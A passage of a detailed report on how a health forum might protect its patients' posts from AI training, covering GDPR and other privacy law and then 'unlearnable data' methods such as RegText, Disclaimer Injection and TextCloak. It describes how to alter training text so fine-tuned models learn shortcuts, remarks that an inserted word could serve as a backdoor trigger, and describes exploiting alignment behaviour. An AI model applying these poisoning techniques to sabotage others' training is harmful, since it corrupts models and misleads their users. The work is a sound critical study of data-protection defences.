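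The draft also gives more weight to the forum's refusal. Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026) reports that, under the draft, developers should avoid sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA. The forum could strengthen its patients' case as well as its own copyright position by putting a refusal in robots.txt. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) adds that developers who publish lists of the sites they scrape are more likely to pass the balancing step. Such lists would show the forum whether those developers had scraped its site, which it currently can't find out. But the public consultation closed only on 30 October 2026, and the guidelines are not final.

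### Health data needs a second justification

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of information about health, religion, sexuality and a few other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, so legitimate interest alone is not enough. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The start-up could argue that patients did this when they posted about their own illnesses, but that argument would not cover Anna's father, who published nothing.

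Large crawls pick up sensitive data by accident. According to Reed Smith's account of the draft guidelines, such collection is not automatically unlawful if the developer has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. This helps a company that crawls billions of pages much more than one that deliberately collects medical data from the health forum. The GDPR may therefore be a stronger obstacle to fine-tuning on this archive than to pretraining on the whole web.

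### Meta's training on public posts

The best-known test of legitimate interest involved Meta's plan to train its AI on its own users' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. Meta paused the plan in 2024 after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator, intervened. The commission then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its chatbot. Users could object through an online form.

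The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne appeals court to stop Meta from training AI on its users' posts. On 23 May the court refused, after a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also considered that Meta was using only public posts, had taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as full names, and let users object or make their posts private. Hamburg's regulator dropped the urgent proceedings it had begun.

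The ruling would help the start-up less than it helped Meta, because Meta could notify its users before training began and they could respond through their accounts. Anna has no account with the start-up. But the court also held that the Article 9 ban covers sensitive information about somebody else in a post only once that person asks for its removal. If other courts agreed, Anna's father would have to find out about the post and complain before the ban protected him. Regulators are still working on the subject. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports recent talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

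### Objecting, and asking for erasure

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to process their data. They must give reasons relating to their own situation. Anna's father, for example, could say that he lives in a small town and doesn't want his illness known there. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh those reasons. Only objections to direct marketing are unconditional.

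Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds, for instance after a successful objection or when the company used the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research.

Both rights work best before training. The start-up can search its files for "anna_73" and delete the exchange in seconds. After training, that exchange and thousands of others have each slightly changed millions or billions of weights, and nobody can identify which changes came from Anna's. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, according to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026).

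The person can make demands about the weights only if the weights still contain personal data. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, and of obtaining such data through questions, even unintentionally, is insignificant. A chatbot that completes "a retired baker in" with the town and the father's medicines is not anonymous. If it has learned only general facts, such as that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the GDPR no longer applies to it.

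Erasure is more practical after fine-tuning than after pretraining. A start-up that kept the original model can delete the exchange and fine-tune again. This takes only hours on an archive of this size, so a small company could collect erasure requests and retrain once a month. A developer who pretrained on trillions of tokens would be unlikely to repeat the whole run for one patient, and would more likely filter the model's answers, which leaves the weights unchanged.

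Neither right would protect the forum's archive as a whole. If one patient in twenty objected successfully, the start-up would still have 9,500 exchanges, and the chatbot would probably be about as good as before. A regulator has more power because it can find the whole collection unlawful and, in serious cases, order the start-up to erase the dataset or even the model.

But the EDPB also considers that, if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. The start-up could face a fine for the training and still keep the general skill of answering patients as the forum's doctors do, which is what the forum most wanted to withhold.

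The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour, but it is harder to enforce abroad. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces, €20 million, and the Dutch regulator later fined it €30.5 million. Clearview maintains that European law doesn't apply to it.

### The EU may loosen the rules

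In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September a draft mentioned the idea only in its preamble, and companies complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this gave them too little certainty. On 21 October the governments agreed on a position that restores the article as 88bis, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

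Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, notes that the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, so the balancing step remains. KIberblick's reading seems closer to how the article works, but a court might well give the company's interests more weight because the law names AI.

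The right to object became weaker during the negotiations. According to the industry group EAIF (2026), the Commission's version gave people a right to object that companies could not override. The Council's version refers instead to the ordinary right in Article 21, under which companies can continue processing the data if their grounds are compelling enough. noyb points out that this right would apply anyway.

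The Council's text is stricter about sensitive data. According to KIberblick, health data may appear in training sets only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A company that scraped a health forum for its medical content would not fit this exception.

The start-up might have a better argument under another article, on *pseudonymised* data, in which codes or invented names replace real ones. Such data would not count as personal for a company that can't work out who the people are. The start-up might say this about "anna_73", but a small town, an occupation and an illness can identify somebody without a name. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the general definition of personal data stays the same.

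None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*), and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission's help.

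### California, Britain and Brazil

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents have their data deleted and stop businesses from selling it. But it largely excludes information that people have made publicly available, so it doesn't cover most forum posts. The right to deletion also covers only data that a business collected directly from the person, whereas a scraper collects it from the forum. The act applies mainly to businesses that have large revenues or data about at least 100,000 people or households, so it may not cover a start-up with 10,000 exchanges.

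A separate Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law also covers developers who substantially change a system through fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tuned on the forum's archive and offered its chatbot to Californians would therefore have to publish a summary, whereas the EU's AI Act would probably not require one. But the summary can be general, and the law gives the forum no right to refuse the use of its archive.

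Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2026 its regulator, the Information Commission, published what it expects of AI developers. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, these expectations broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and sensitive data.

Brazil's data-protection law resembles the GDPR, but its right to object is narrower. When a company uses personal data without consent, the person can object only if the company is breaking the law. In July 2024, the Brazilian regulator nevertheless stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban the following month, after Meta agreed to inform people and make objecting easier.

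### Is there a "right to protect data"?

Java and colleagues present RegText, which adds rare words to a text, as a first attempt to put one principle of a "right to protect data" into practice. They describe this right as a fundamental principle of several laws that lets people keep control over how others use their data, and they say that the European, Californian and Brazilian laws provide a right to object. These laws contain only narrower rights, not a general right to control how others use one's data.

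| Law | What a person can demand | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 21 | That a company stop using the data | The company relies on legitimate interest or a public task, and has no compelling grounds to continue |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erasure | A listed ground applies, such as unlawful use, and no exception does |
| California's privacy act | Deletion | The business collected the data from the person, and it is not publicly available information |
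| California's privacy act | An end to selling the data or sharing it for targeted advertising | The data is not publicly available information; training by the business itself is not a sale |
| Brazil's data-protection law | That a company stop using the data without consent | The company is breaking the law |

Java and colleagues also write that data-protection laws cover publicly accessible information, which is true of the GDPR but much less so of California's act. Singapore's law, another they mention, lets organisations collect publicly available personal data without consent.

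Using RegText to add rare words to a dataset doesn't exercise any of the rights in the table. It changes the text but not the legal duties of the model owner, who may lawfully train on the result, remove the words or ignore them. If a person objects under Article 21, the company must answer and may have to stop processing that person's data.

RegText and the right to object are also available to different people. RegText selects words based on patterns across a whole labelled dataset, so the forum could use it, but Anna, with one post, could not. The right to object belongs to Anna and her father, not the forum.

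The best argument for the claim is that RegText could serve the same purpose as the law where people can't enforce it. People can't object to training on a text if they can't find out who did it. If RegText works at all, altering the text protects it from unknown model owners in any country.

The forum's own duties offer a firmer legal basis for a technical defence. The GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their services. In 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million for failing to do so, after scrapers had collected details of about 533 million Facebook users. A forum could cite rate limits or bot detection as steps it takes to comply. RegText would be a poor substitute, because it adds words to Anna's question without removing her father's town, occupation and medicines.

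## How can labelled text be altered so that training on it teaches the wrong thing?

RegText adds words to text to stop a model from learning a task from it, an idea that comes from work on photographs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to pictures. People see nothing unusual in them, but a model trained on them learns almost nothing about their content.

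The noise makes training too easy. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. If it gives the correct category "cat" a probability of 0.5, the training program corrects that category's score with a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. So if a pattern in the noise reveals the correct category, the model's probabilities approach 1 within a few hundred steps, the corrections shrink to almost nothing, and the model never learns what a cat looks like. Shahid, in *How to Take Back Control of Your Data*, compares this to a teacher who tells pupils which answer to mark for every trigonometry question, so that they do well on that test but badly on the next one.

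### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues find the noise by solving this problem:

min_θ (1/N) Σ min_δᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ no larger than ε

Here xᵢ is one of N pictures, yᵢ is its label, δᵢ is its noise, and f_θ is a surrogate model with weights θ. The limit ε keeps the noise too faint to notice.

The inner minimisation keeps the surrogate fixed and adjusts the noise to reduce the loss L. The outer minimisation keeps the noise fixed and trains the surrogate on the noisy pictures, as a model owner would. The data owner starts with an untrained surrogate and alternates between the two steps until the loss drops below a chosen threshold, then discards the surrogate and publishes the noisy pictures.

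Neither step measures how the model performs on clean pictures, although the owner wants it to perform poorly there. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, explain that optimising for that goal directly is intractable for deep neural networks, but the substitute, which needs less computation, worked well on pictures.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, a model trained on clean data had a test accuracy of about 95%. Adding different noise to each training picture cut accuracy to about 20%, and adding the same noise to every picture in a category cut it to about 16%. Random guessing would score 10%. But when Huang and colleagues altered only part of the training data, the model did about as well as one trained on the clean part alone.

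To find out why the noise works, Yu and colleagues then trained a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to guess each picture's label from the noise alone. It matched 100% of the labels, while the same kind of model trained on the clean pictures matched only 49.9%. So the noise worked like a very simple code for the label. Yu and colleagues then made simple codes of their own without any optimisation, and these protected the pictures just as well. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, this took seconds instead of dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* follows the same reasoning and, according to its subtitle, uses only linear classifiers to construct the noise.

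 The motivation, according to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), is that simple linear models can recognise the noise from many existing methods.

### From pixels to words

Text is harder to alter than images because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) therefore replaces the inner minimisation with a search for the best single word to swap in each text.

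A language model represents every word as a list of numbers, called its vector. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each number in a vector rose slightly. For a word w in the text, Li, Liu and Gao choose the replacement s that minimises

e_s · ∇L(e_w)

where e_s is the vector of the candidate word and ∇L(e_w) is the gradient for the vector of w. The product estimates how much the swap would lower the loss. One pass forwards and backwards through the model yields the gradients for every position in the text, and a single matrix multiplication then scores every possible swap.

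The word swap that lowers the loss most may ruin the sentence. Li, Liu and Gao tried to prevent this by allowing only replacements whose vectors were similar enough to the original word's. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the program replaced "charming" with "award-winning". With a threshold of 0.9, it chose "lovely", but the search became much slower and the altered text gave little protection. The rule also let through some odd swaps, such as changing "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief" in a film review.

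The altered text kept small models from learning any of the three tasks tested, which used short film reviews, AGNews (news items in four categories) and questions about passages of text. On both the reviews and the news, swaps from the first round, which used an untrained surrogate, worked better than swaps from the last round, so the alternating optimisation seemed unnecessary.

Li, Liu and Gao found out why by sorting the first-round replacement words by category. No word appeared in more than one category, and in each news category five words accounted for at least 91% of the replacements. The replacement words therefore indicated the label in a simple way, like the patterns Yu and colleagues found in pictures.

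Symbols added by hand to the training text can stop a model from learning a task properly. In one test, "!" was added to the end of every positive review and "@" to the end of every negative one, and for questions about a passage, a symbol was placed around the answer. These hints stopped BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models with more than 100 million weights each, from learning the tasks properly. In another test, the letter "a" was inserted only into the world news items. BERT then correctly classified 1.5% of unseen world news items and 93% of the other items. On the film reviews, BERT's gradients, which determine the corrections to its weights, fell to almost zero after about 250 training steps, as expected if the symbols let it predict the labels without learning from the rest of the text.

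The hints also work when only some people use them. Li, Liu and Gao altered 90% of the film reviews in a training set and left the rest clean. Adding the altered reviews to the clean ones raised test accuracy by one point, while adding the same reviews without hints raised it by four.

The word search did not scale. One round took about four hours for 3,200 news items on a single graphics card, and more than ten hours for 1,000 questions. At the rate for news items, the 96,000 AGNews items that Java and colleagues later used would take five days per round. The surrogate had fewer than four million weights, while the models in this report's later experiments have billions. The search also needs the surrogate's weights, a batch of labelled texts and, in practice, some guess about what the model owner will use. The hand-written hints need no search, but a model owner who notices an "@" after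 every bad review can delete them all with one command.

### How RegText chooses its words

Java and colleagues wanted something less obvious than a symbol that needed no surrogate. RegText takes words from the dataset itself and chooses them by counting. Java and colleagues divide the words in a labelled dataset into three kinds:

- **Genuine** words bear on the label. "Good" and "boring" tell a reader something about a film review.
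- **Spurious** words go with a label without being a reason for it. If critics who mention the director Christopher Nolan mostly liked the film, "Nolan" predicts a positive review, but the name isn't praise.
- **Useless** words, such as "the" and "movie", say nothing about the label.

RegText tries to find spurious words by giving every word w a score for every label y:

score(w, y) = log₂( p(w,y)^k / (p(w) × p(y)) ) − λ × log₂(1 + F_w)

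Here p(w,y) is the share of words in the dataset that are w and appear in a text with label y, p(w) is the share that are w, and p(y) is the share that appear in texts with label y. F_w is the number of times w occurs. When k is 1, the first part is *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. That measure gives too high a score to words that occur only once, so Java and colleagues set k to 3. The second part penalises common words, and they set its strength λ to 2.

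Suppose a collection of reviews contains 10,000 words, half of them in positive reviews. "Nolan" occurs ten times, always in positive reviews, so p(w,y) and p(w) are both 0.001 and p(y) is 0.5. The first part of the score is log₂(0.001³ / 0.0005) = −18.93. The penalty is 2 × log₂(11) = 6.92, and subtracting it gives a score of −25.85.

| Word | Kind | Occurrences | In positive reviews | Score for "positive" |
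|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | Spurious | 10 | 10 | −25.9 |
| good | Genuine | 200 | 160 | −26.6 |
| the | Useless | 600 | 300 | −28.6 |

RegText picks "Nolan", the word with the highest score. In practice, it would drop "the" and other very common words, as well as punctuation, before ranking.

The program then goes through the texts, skipping those of ten words or fewer. In each longer text, it inserts top-ranked words for the text's label at up to ten random positions. The labels stay the same. For film reviews and news, Java and colleagues used only one word per label, so every positive review of more than ten words received the same word. In one sports story, the program inserted "piston" into a phrase about the owners of a racing circuit, producing "a stinging attack piston on". Processing 18,126 examples took about 27 seconds.

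Java and colleagues report inserting words at 1% of the positions, which would round down to no insertions in a text of fewer than 100 words. Their printed examples are much shorter, yet each has two inserted words, so the experiments probably used a higher share, at least for short texts.

### What the penalty for common words does

With these settings, the score barely depends on how rare a word is. Let r be the share of a word's occurrences that fall in texts with label y. With k = 3 and λ = 2, the formula simplifies to

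score = 3 × log₂ r + 2 × log₂( F_w / (1 + F_w) ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every word with that label. The cube in the first part of the original formula favours common words almost exactly as much as the penalty counts against them, which leaves mostly r, the measure of how one-sided the word is.

The small remaining frequency term favours common words. A word that occurs 100 times, always in positive reviews, would score −25.6 and rank above "Nolan". A word that occurs once, in a positive review, would score −27.6 and rank below "good". RegText still tends to pick fairly rare words, because few common words occur under only one label. A larger λ would favour rare words more strongly. The formula doesn't separate spurious words from genuine sentiment words that occur under only one label. The inserted words in the printed examples include "karzai", presumably from stories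 about the Afghan president, but also "inedible", which is a genuine criticism of a restaurant.

### What happened to six models

Java and colleagues tested RegText on three datasets. IMDb contains film reviews to label as positive or negative, and AGNews contains news articles to sort into four categories. The third, which they call Polarity, combines ten tasks from the Natural Instructions collection, such as detecting insults or judging reviews. They tested the models fine-tuned on Polarity with new tasks of a similar kind. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the scores after fine-tuning on clean text and on protected text, in per cent.

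| Model | IMDb | AGNews | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 / 97.8 / 87.5 | 77.9 / 98.0 / 83.5 | 63.7 / 72.1 / 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 / 96.7 / 82.0 | 34.5 / 91.0 / 38.0 | 33.4 / 64.7 / 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.6 / 97.0 / 87.0 | 39.0 / 80.0 / 44.0 | 58.6 / 65.8 / 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 / 97.0 / 84.0 | 64.0 / 92.0 / 53.0 | 15.4 / 66.1 / 57.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7 / 97.0 / 74.0 | 82.0 / 90.0 / 72.0 | 49.9 / 65.1 / 57.1 |
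| Phi-3-medium-Instruct | 93.8 / 96.0 / 88.0 | 79.7 / 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.2 / 65.6 / 56.9 |

In nine of the 18 cases, the model trained on text protected by RegText ended up below its zero-shot score, so the protection removed more than the whole gain from training. For example, clean IMDb reviews raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 6.2 points, but the protected reviews left it 10.3 points below the clean result, a loss equal to 166% of the gain. The protection was weakest for Mistral-7B on Polarity, where clean text raised the score by 50.6 points and RegText removed only 8.1 of them, or 16%.

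Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, as with Phi-4 on the school science questions. On Polarity, an answer is correct only if it matches the expected wording exactly, and Mistral-7B scored 15.4% before fine-tuning. It could still learn the format from protected text, because RegText doesn't change the answers.

A protection can also easily look strong on IMDb. GPT-4o-mini labelled 91.6% of the reviews correctly without fine-tuning, so a model owner had little reason to train on them. AGNews is a better test because fine-tuning on clean text raised GPT-4o-mini's score there by 20 points. RegText removed 72% of that gain.

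The paper gives Llama-3.1-8B's score on protected Polarity data as 45.9% in the main results and the random-word test, but as 40.9% in the appendix. Protection removes 60% of the gain by the first figure and 76% by the second.

Java and colleagues also compared RegText with the word search by Li, Liu and Gao. The search is so slow that they used it on only 500 of 22,500 film reviews, 3,200 of 96,000 news items and about 4,000 of 8,778 Polarity examples, and left the rest clean. With RegText, they altered nearly all the longer texts. A model will do well when 98% of its training reviews are clean, so the results don't show which method is stronger when owners apply it to all their text.

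Java and colleagues write that the word search performs much like clean data and doesn't reduce test accuracy as RegText does, but one entry in their table conflicts with this. In that entry, GPT-4o-mini scores 5.7 points below its zero-shot score on AGNews after training on the mixed data, or 72.2%. If that is correct, altering about 3% of the news items did more damage than RegText's 83.5%. This seems unlikely because the other models scored about as well on the mixed data as on the clean data, so the entry may be an error.

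### Does the choice of word matter?

To check whether RegText's word ranking helps, Java and colleagues inserted randomly chosen words from the dataset at the same positions. Random words reduced the gain from fine-tuning, but the ranked words reduced it more. Fine-tuning on clean Polarity data raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 31.3 points. The gain was 20.3 points with random words and 12.5 with RegText's words. The Instruct version gained 7.3 points from clean data and 2.9 with random words, but with RegText's words it fell 7.5 points below its zero-shot score.

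However, the paper doesn't report whether each random word appeared under only one label. If the same random words appeared under every label, they would give no clue to the label, and the test would show only that words tied to a label work better than words that aren't. A fairer test of the ranking would tie one random word to each label. The results with "!" and "@" suggest that this might work about as well.

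Java and colleagues give a different reason for their choice of words. They argue that rare words carry more information, because a word that occurs f times among N words has an information content of −log(f/N). In the 10,000-word example, "Nolan" carries about ten bits and "the" about four. They then suggest that the strength of the learning signal from a word is proportional to its information content, so that rare words influence a model's weights most. They presented this link as a theoretical result in their 2024 preprint but as a hypothesis in the final version.

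The evidence for this is a single small experiment, which trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, from scratch on reviews and tweets. The LSTM had a hidden layer of only 32 units. When the gradients for each word were added up over ten rounds of training, the total was smaller for more common words. The measurement was not repeated on any of the six models in the main experiments, which are far larger and had already learned a great deal before fine-tuning.

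Java and colleagues conclude that the learning signal from a word approaches zero as its count grows without limit. But in a corpus ten times as large, "the" would still make up about 6% of the words and so carry about four bits. A word's information content falls to zero only if the whole corpus consists of that word.

The more serious problem is that inserting a word makes it common. "Edie" may have been rare in the original film reviews, but after RegText has put it into thousands of positive ones, it is among the most frequent words in the dataset. If common words hardly influence training, this one shouldn't either. It seems more likely that RegText works for the reason Yu and colleagues gave for pictures, which is that the inserted word predicts the label perfectly and the model learns that instead of the task. All but one of the models trained on protected IMDb reviews fitted 100%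 of their training examples, and the exception fitted 99.9%.

### What RegText needs from the owner

RegText needs labels, and the health forum's data has none. The outputs are doctors' answers, each several paragraphs long and different from the rest. The forum could sort its questions by topic and add "piston" to every question about the heart, but a start-up that fine-tunes a model on the exchanges trains it to write the answers, not to name the topic. The word "piston" is almost no help in predicting whether a particular patient may take ibuprofen.

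The method also depends on few people inspecting the data closely. With one word per label, an analyst who counts words will find that "edie" occurs in nearly every positive review and almost no negative one. A clean copy of a single review would also reveal the word, just as one leaked picture exposes noise shared by a whole category. Java and colleagues used up to 100 different words on Polarity, which makes the pattern harder to spot, and the model they tested still finished below its zero-shot score.

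Somebody who knows the inserted word could probably also control the trained model by adding "edie" to any review they want it to label positive. This resembles a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger in a model's training data. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish backdoors from unlearnable data because a backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance intact, while unlearnable data is supposed to ruin it. A shortcut word might both ruin ordinary performance and act as a trigger.

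Java and colleagues acknowledge that RegText doesn't work as it stands for Chinese or Japanese, because it splits text at spaces, and that its protection varies a lot with the random choice of positions.

RegText does little outside classification. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to the six tasks they used to test TextCloak, Qwen3-8B's average score after fine-tuning fell only from 69.4% to 67.6%.

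## Can text be made unlearnable for today's large language models?

Two methods published in 2026 greatly lowered the scores of current language models, but the researchers tested them only on exam questions, short factual questions and small programming tasks, not on long written answers like those of the forum's doctors. Earlier protections, including RegText, barely affect current models.

Inserting a word that reveals a label barely lowers the training loss on a doctor's 200-word answer, because the loss is averaged over every word. In their survey of unlearnable data, Li and colleagues treat classification and text generation as separate problems. For classification, a protection only has to hide the clues to a category, while for generation it has to stop the model from learning useful representations of the text at all.

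Today's models also start fine-tuning with far more knowledge, so an odd word or two in a question does little to hide its meaning.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the older methods to Qwen3-8B for comparison with TextCloak. Clean text had improved the model by 11.1 points on average. RegText reduced this gain by only 1.8 points, and the word search by Li, Liu and Gao reduced it by 1.9. MEM, which inserts three or five optimised tokens and was built for models that match pictures to captions, reduced it by 1.8 or 2.3. As a control, Zhao and colleagues also added five random tokens from a model's vocabulary to the end of each question. This reduced the gain by 2.7 points, more than any of the three methods did.

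### Using a chatbot's caution against the model owner

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests as part of a process called alignment. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, tried to use this training to protect text. Their method, Disclaimer Injection, puts a short, stern safety warning before each question and leaves the question and answer unchanged. A separate language model writes a pool of warnings, and the program picks one at random for each question so that a model trained on the text can't adapt to a fixed phrase.

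A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Zhang and Sun collected these numbers for hazardous requests and ordinary questions, then trained a small neural network to distinguish the two. It classified 12,606 of 13,900 inputs (91%) correctly, so the language model seems to process hazardous requests differently. Zhang and Sun reasoned that adding a warning to an ordinary question would make the model process it like a hazardous request. Fine-tuning on many such questions would then teach the model to handle the whole task with the layers it uses for refusals, even when later questions have no warning.

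One study fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, on four sets of questions. GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. Seq2Sick, one of two older methods tested for comparison, makes small changes to the wording.

| Questions | Clean text (%) | Seq2Sick (%) | Disclaimer Injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which needs facts from several articles | 63.4 | 61.4 | 38.4 |
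| FreshQA, about facts that change over time | 39.7 | 38.7 | 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA, about common misconceptions | 61.0 | 58.0 | 41.5 |
| SimpleQuestions, about single facts | 55.3 | 50.2 | 26.5 |

On HotpotQA, the score fell by 25 points, which is 39% of the clean score. Zhang and Sun call this a 65% drop, which doesn't match their figures. They report low scores after full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and for five other models, including one with 70 billion weights.

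To find out where the damage occurs, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the next word changed:

effect of layer l = D_KL( p(next word) ‖ p₋ₗ(next word) )

Here p is the model's usual probabilities, p₋ₗ is its probabilities without layer l, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Some layers had almost no effect on the answer to an ordinary question in the model trained on clean text, but a clear effect in the model trained on protected text. Zhang and Sun then copied these layers from the model trained on protected text into the other. The combined model failed at the fine-tuning task but could still answer unrelated questions.

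The copying experiment is good evidence that the damage is in those layers, but weaker evidence that the damage has anything to do with refusals. Zhang and Sun give no score for the combined model, and they don't show that the same layers become active when an ordinary chatbot refuses a request. Their example of a failure is a wrong answer rather than a refusal. When asked where the film *Torpedo Bay* was shot, the damaged model described a New Zealand drama instead of answering Italy and France.

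A test in the final version of the paper, from July 2026, makes the explanation harder to accept. Zhang and Sun trained the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no alignment training, on protected text and aligned it afterwards. It scored 29.1% on TruthfulQA, against 56.5% with clean text, a fall of 27 points. The already aligned version lost only 20 points. The base model had no refusal behaviour for the warnings to trigger while it was learning from the protected text. Zhang and Sun take the result as a sign of robustness, yet they also list dependence on alignment as a limitation of the method.

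A simpler explanation is possible. Every protected training question began with a warning and no test question did, so the model may have learned to answer questions that follow a warning and then done badly without one. A control that put an equally long but harmless sentence, perhaps about the weather, in front of each question could separate the two explanations. If that did as much damage, alignment would have little to do with it. Neither the January preprint by Zhang and Sun nor the final version includes this control. The final version instead adds the base-model test and versions of TruthfulQA in Malay and Chinese. The printed example of a warning also changed between the preprint and the final version, from a sentence announcing instructions for something harmful to an ordinary product warning, while the main results stayed identical.

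Both versions also lack a zero-shot score, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning the warnings removed. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct could answer 50% of the HotpotQA questions before fine-tuning, the warnings removed 187% of the gain and left the model worse than before. If it could answer only 20%, they removed 58%, and training on the protected text was still worth doing. On FreshQA, the model probably did get worse, because its final score was only 4%.

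### How TextCloak trains a rewriter

Zhao and colleagues did include both controls when they tested TextCloak. Instead of adding a fixed kind of sentence, TextCloak has a language model, Llama-3-8B, reword the questions. It trains this rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding versions that do the most harm to a model fine-tuned on them. One round works as follows:

1. The program gives the rewriter a batch of clean questions and answers. The rewriter must reword only the questions, working in subtle reasoning cues or changes of framing that a model might mistake for something useful. It must not give away the answer or add anything a reader would find out of place.
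2. The rewriter produces four versions of the batch.
3. For each version, the program fine-tunes a fresh copy of the surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, and measures its errors on eight clean questions (four for programming).
4. The program combines these errors with scores for meaning and fluency into a single reward.
5. The program adjusts the rewriter's weights to make the versions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

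The reward is

reward = degradation + min(0, meaning − 0.9) + min(0, fluency − 0.9)

Degradation is the surrogate's error after training on the rewritten batch minus its error after training on the clean batch. A similarity score measures meaning and a GPT-2 score measures fluency, and both are used to judge whether a rewrite is close enough to the original. To calculate fluency, the program divides the perplexity of each clean text by that of its rewritten version, caps the result at 1, and averages over the batch. If the perplexity rises from 18 to 24, the score is 0.75 and the reward falls by 0.15. Raising the meaning or fluency score above 0.9 does not increase the reward.

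The error after clean training is the same for all four versions, so the program can leave it out when comparing them. Suppose the surrogate's errors after training on the four versions are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.75. The first three versions pass both thresholds, but the fourth scores only 0.80 for meaning, so its reward falls to 0.65. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.50, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.09:

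| Version | Error | Penalty | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | +1.6 |

The rewriter learns to write more like D, even though D strayed too far from the original meaning. The thresholds are therefore penalties, not firm limits, though the finished rewrites scored 0.95 for meaning on average. To keep training stable, one rule limits how much the rewriter can change in a single update, and another penalises it for drifting far from the original Llama-3-8B.

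In one mathematics problem, the trained rewriter inserted the words "After locating the other endpoint". A reader would hardly notice the change, and it doesn't affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the phrase as a shortcut that stops the model from learning to solve new problems, but they don't test what a model learns from this phrase alone.

The surrogate gets only one training step on each version, whereas a model owner would normally take many. The method therefore assumes that the harm after one step predicts the harm after a full run. The measurement is also noisy because it uses only eight questions. But taking a single step makes it practical to train the rewriter, which took between an hour and a half and 20 hours per task on one graphics processor. The trained rewriter then processed each training set in under ten minutes. At the speed it reached on medical examination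 questions, it would need about 37 minutes for the forum's 10,000 exchanges.

### What TextCloak did to Qwen3-8B

TextCloak lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 69.4% to 51.7%, below the zero-shot average of 58.3%. Results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Gain from clean text (points) | Lost with TextCloak (points) | Gain removed by TextCloak | Lost with five random tokens at the end (points) |
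|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 13.2 | 54.2 | 411% | 0.7 |
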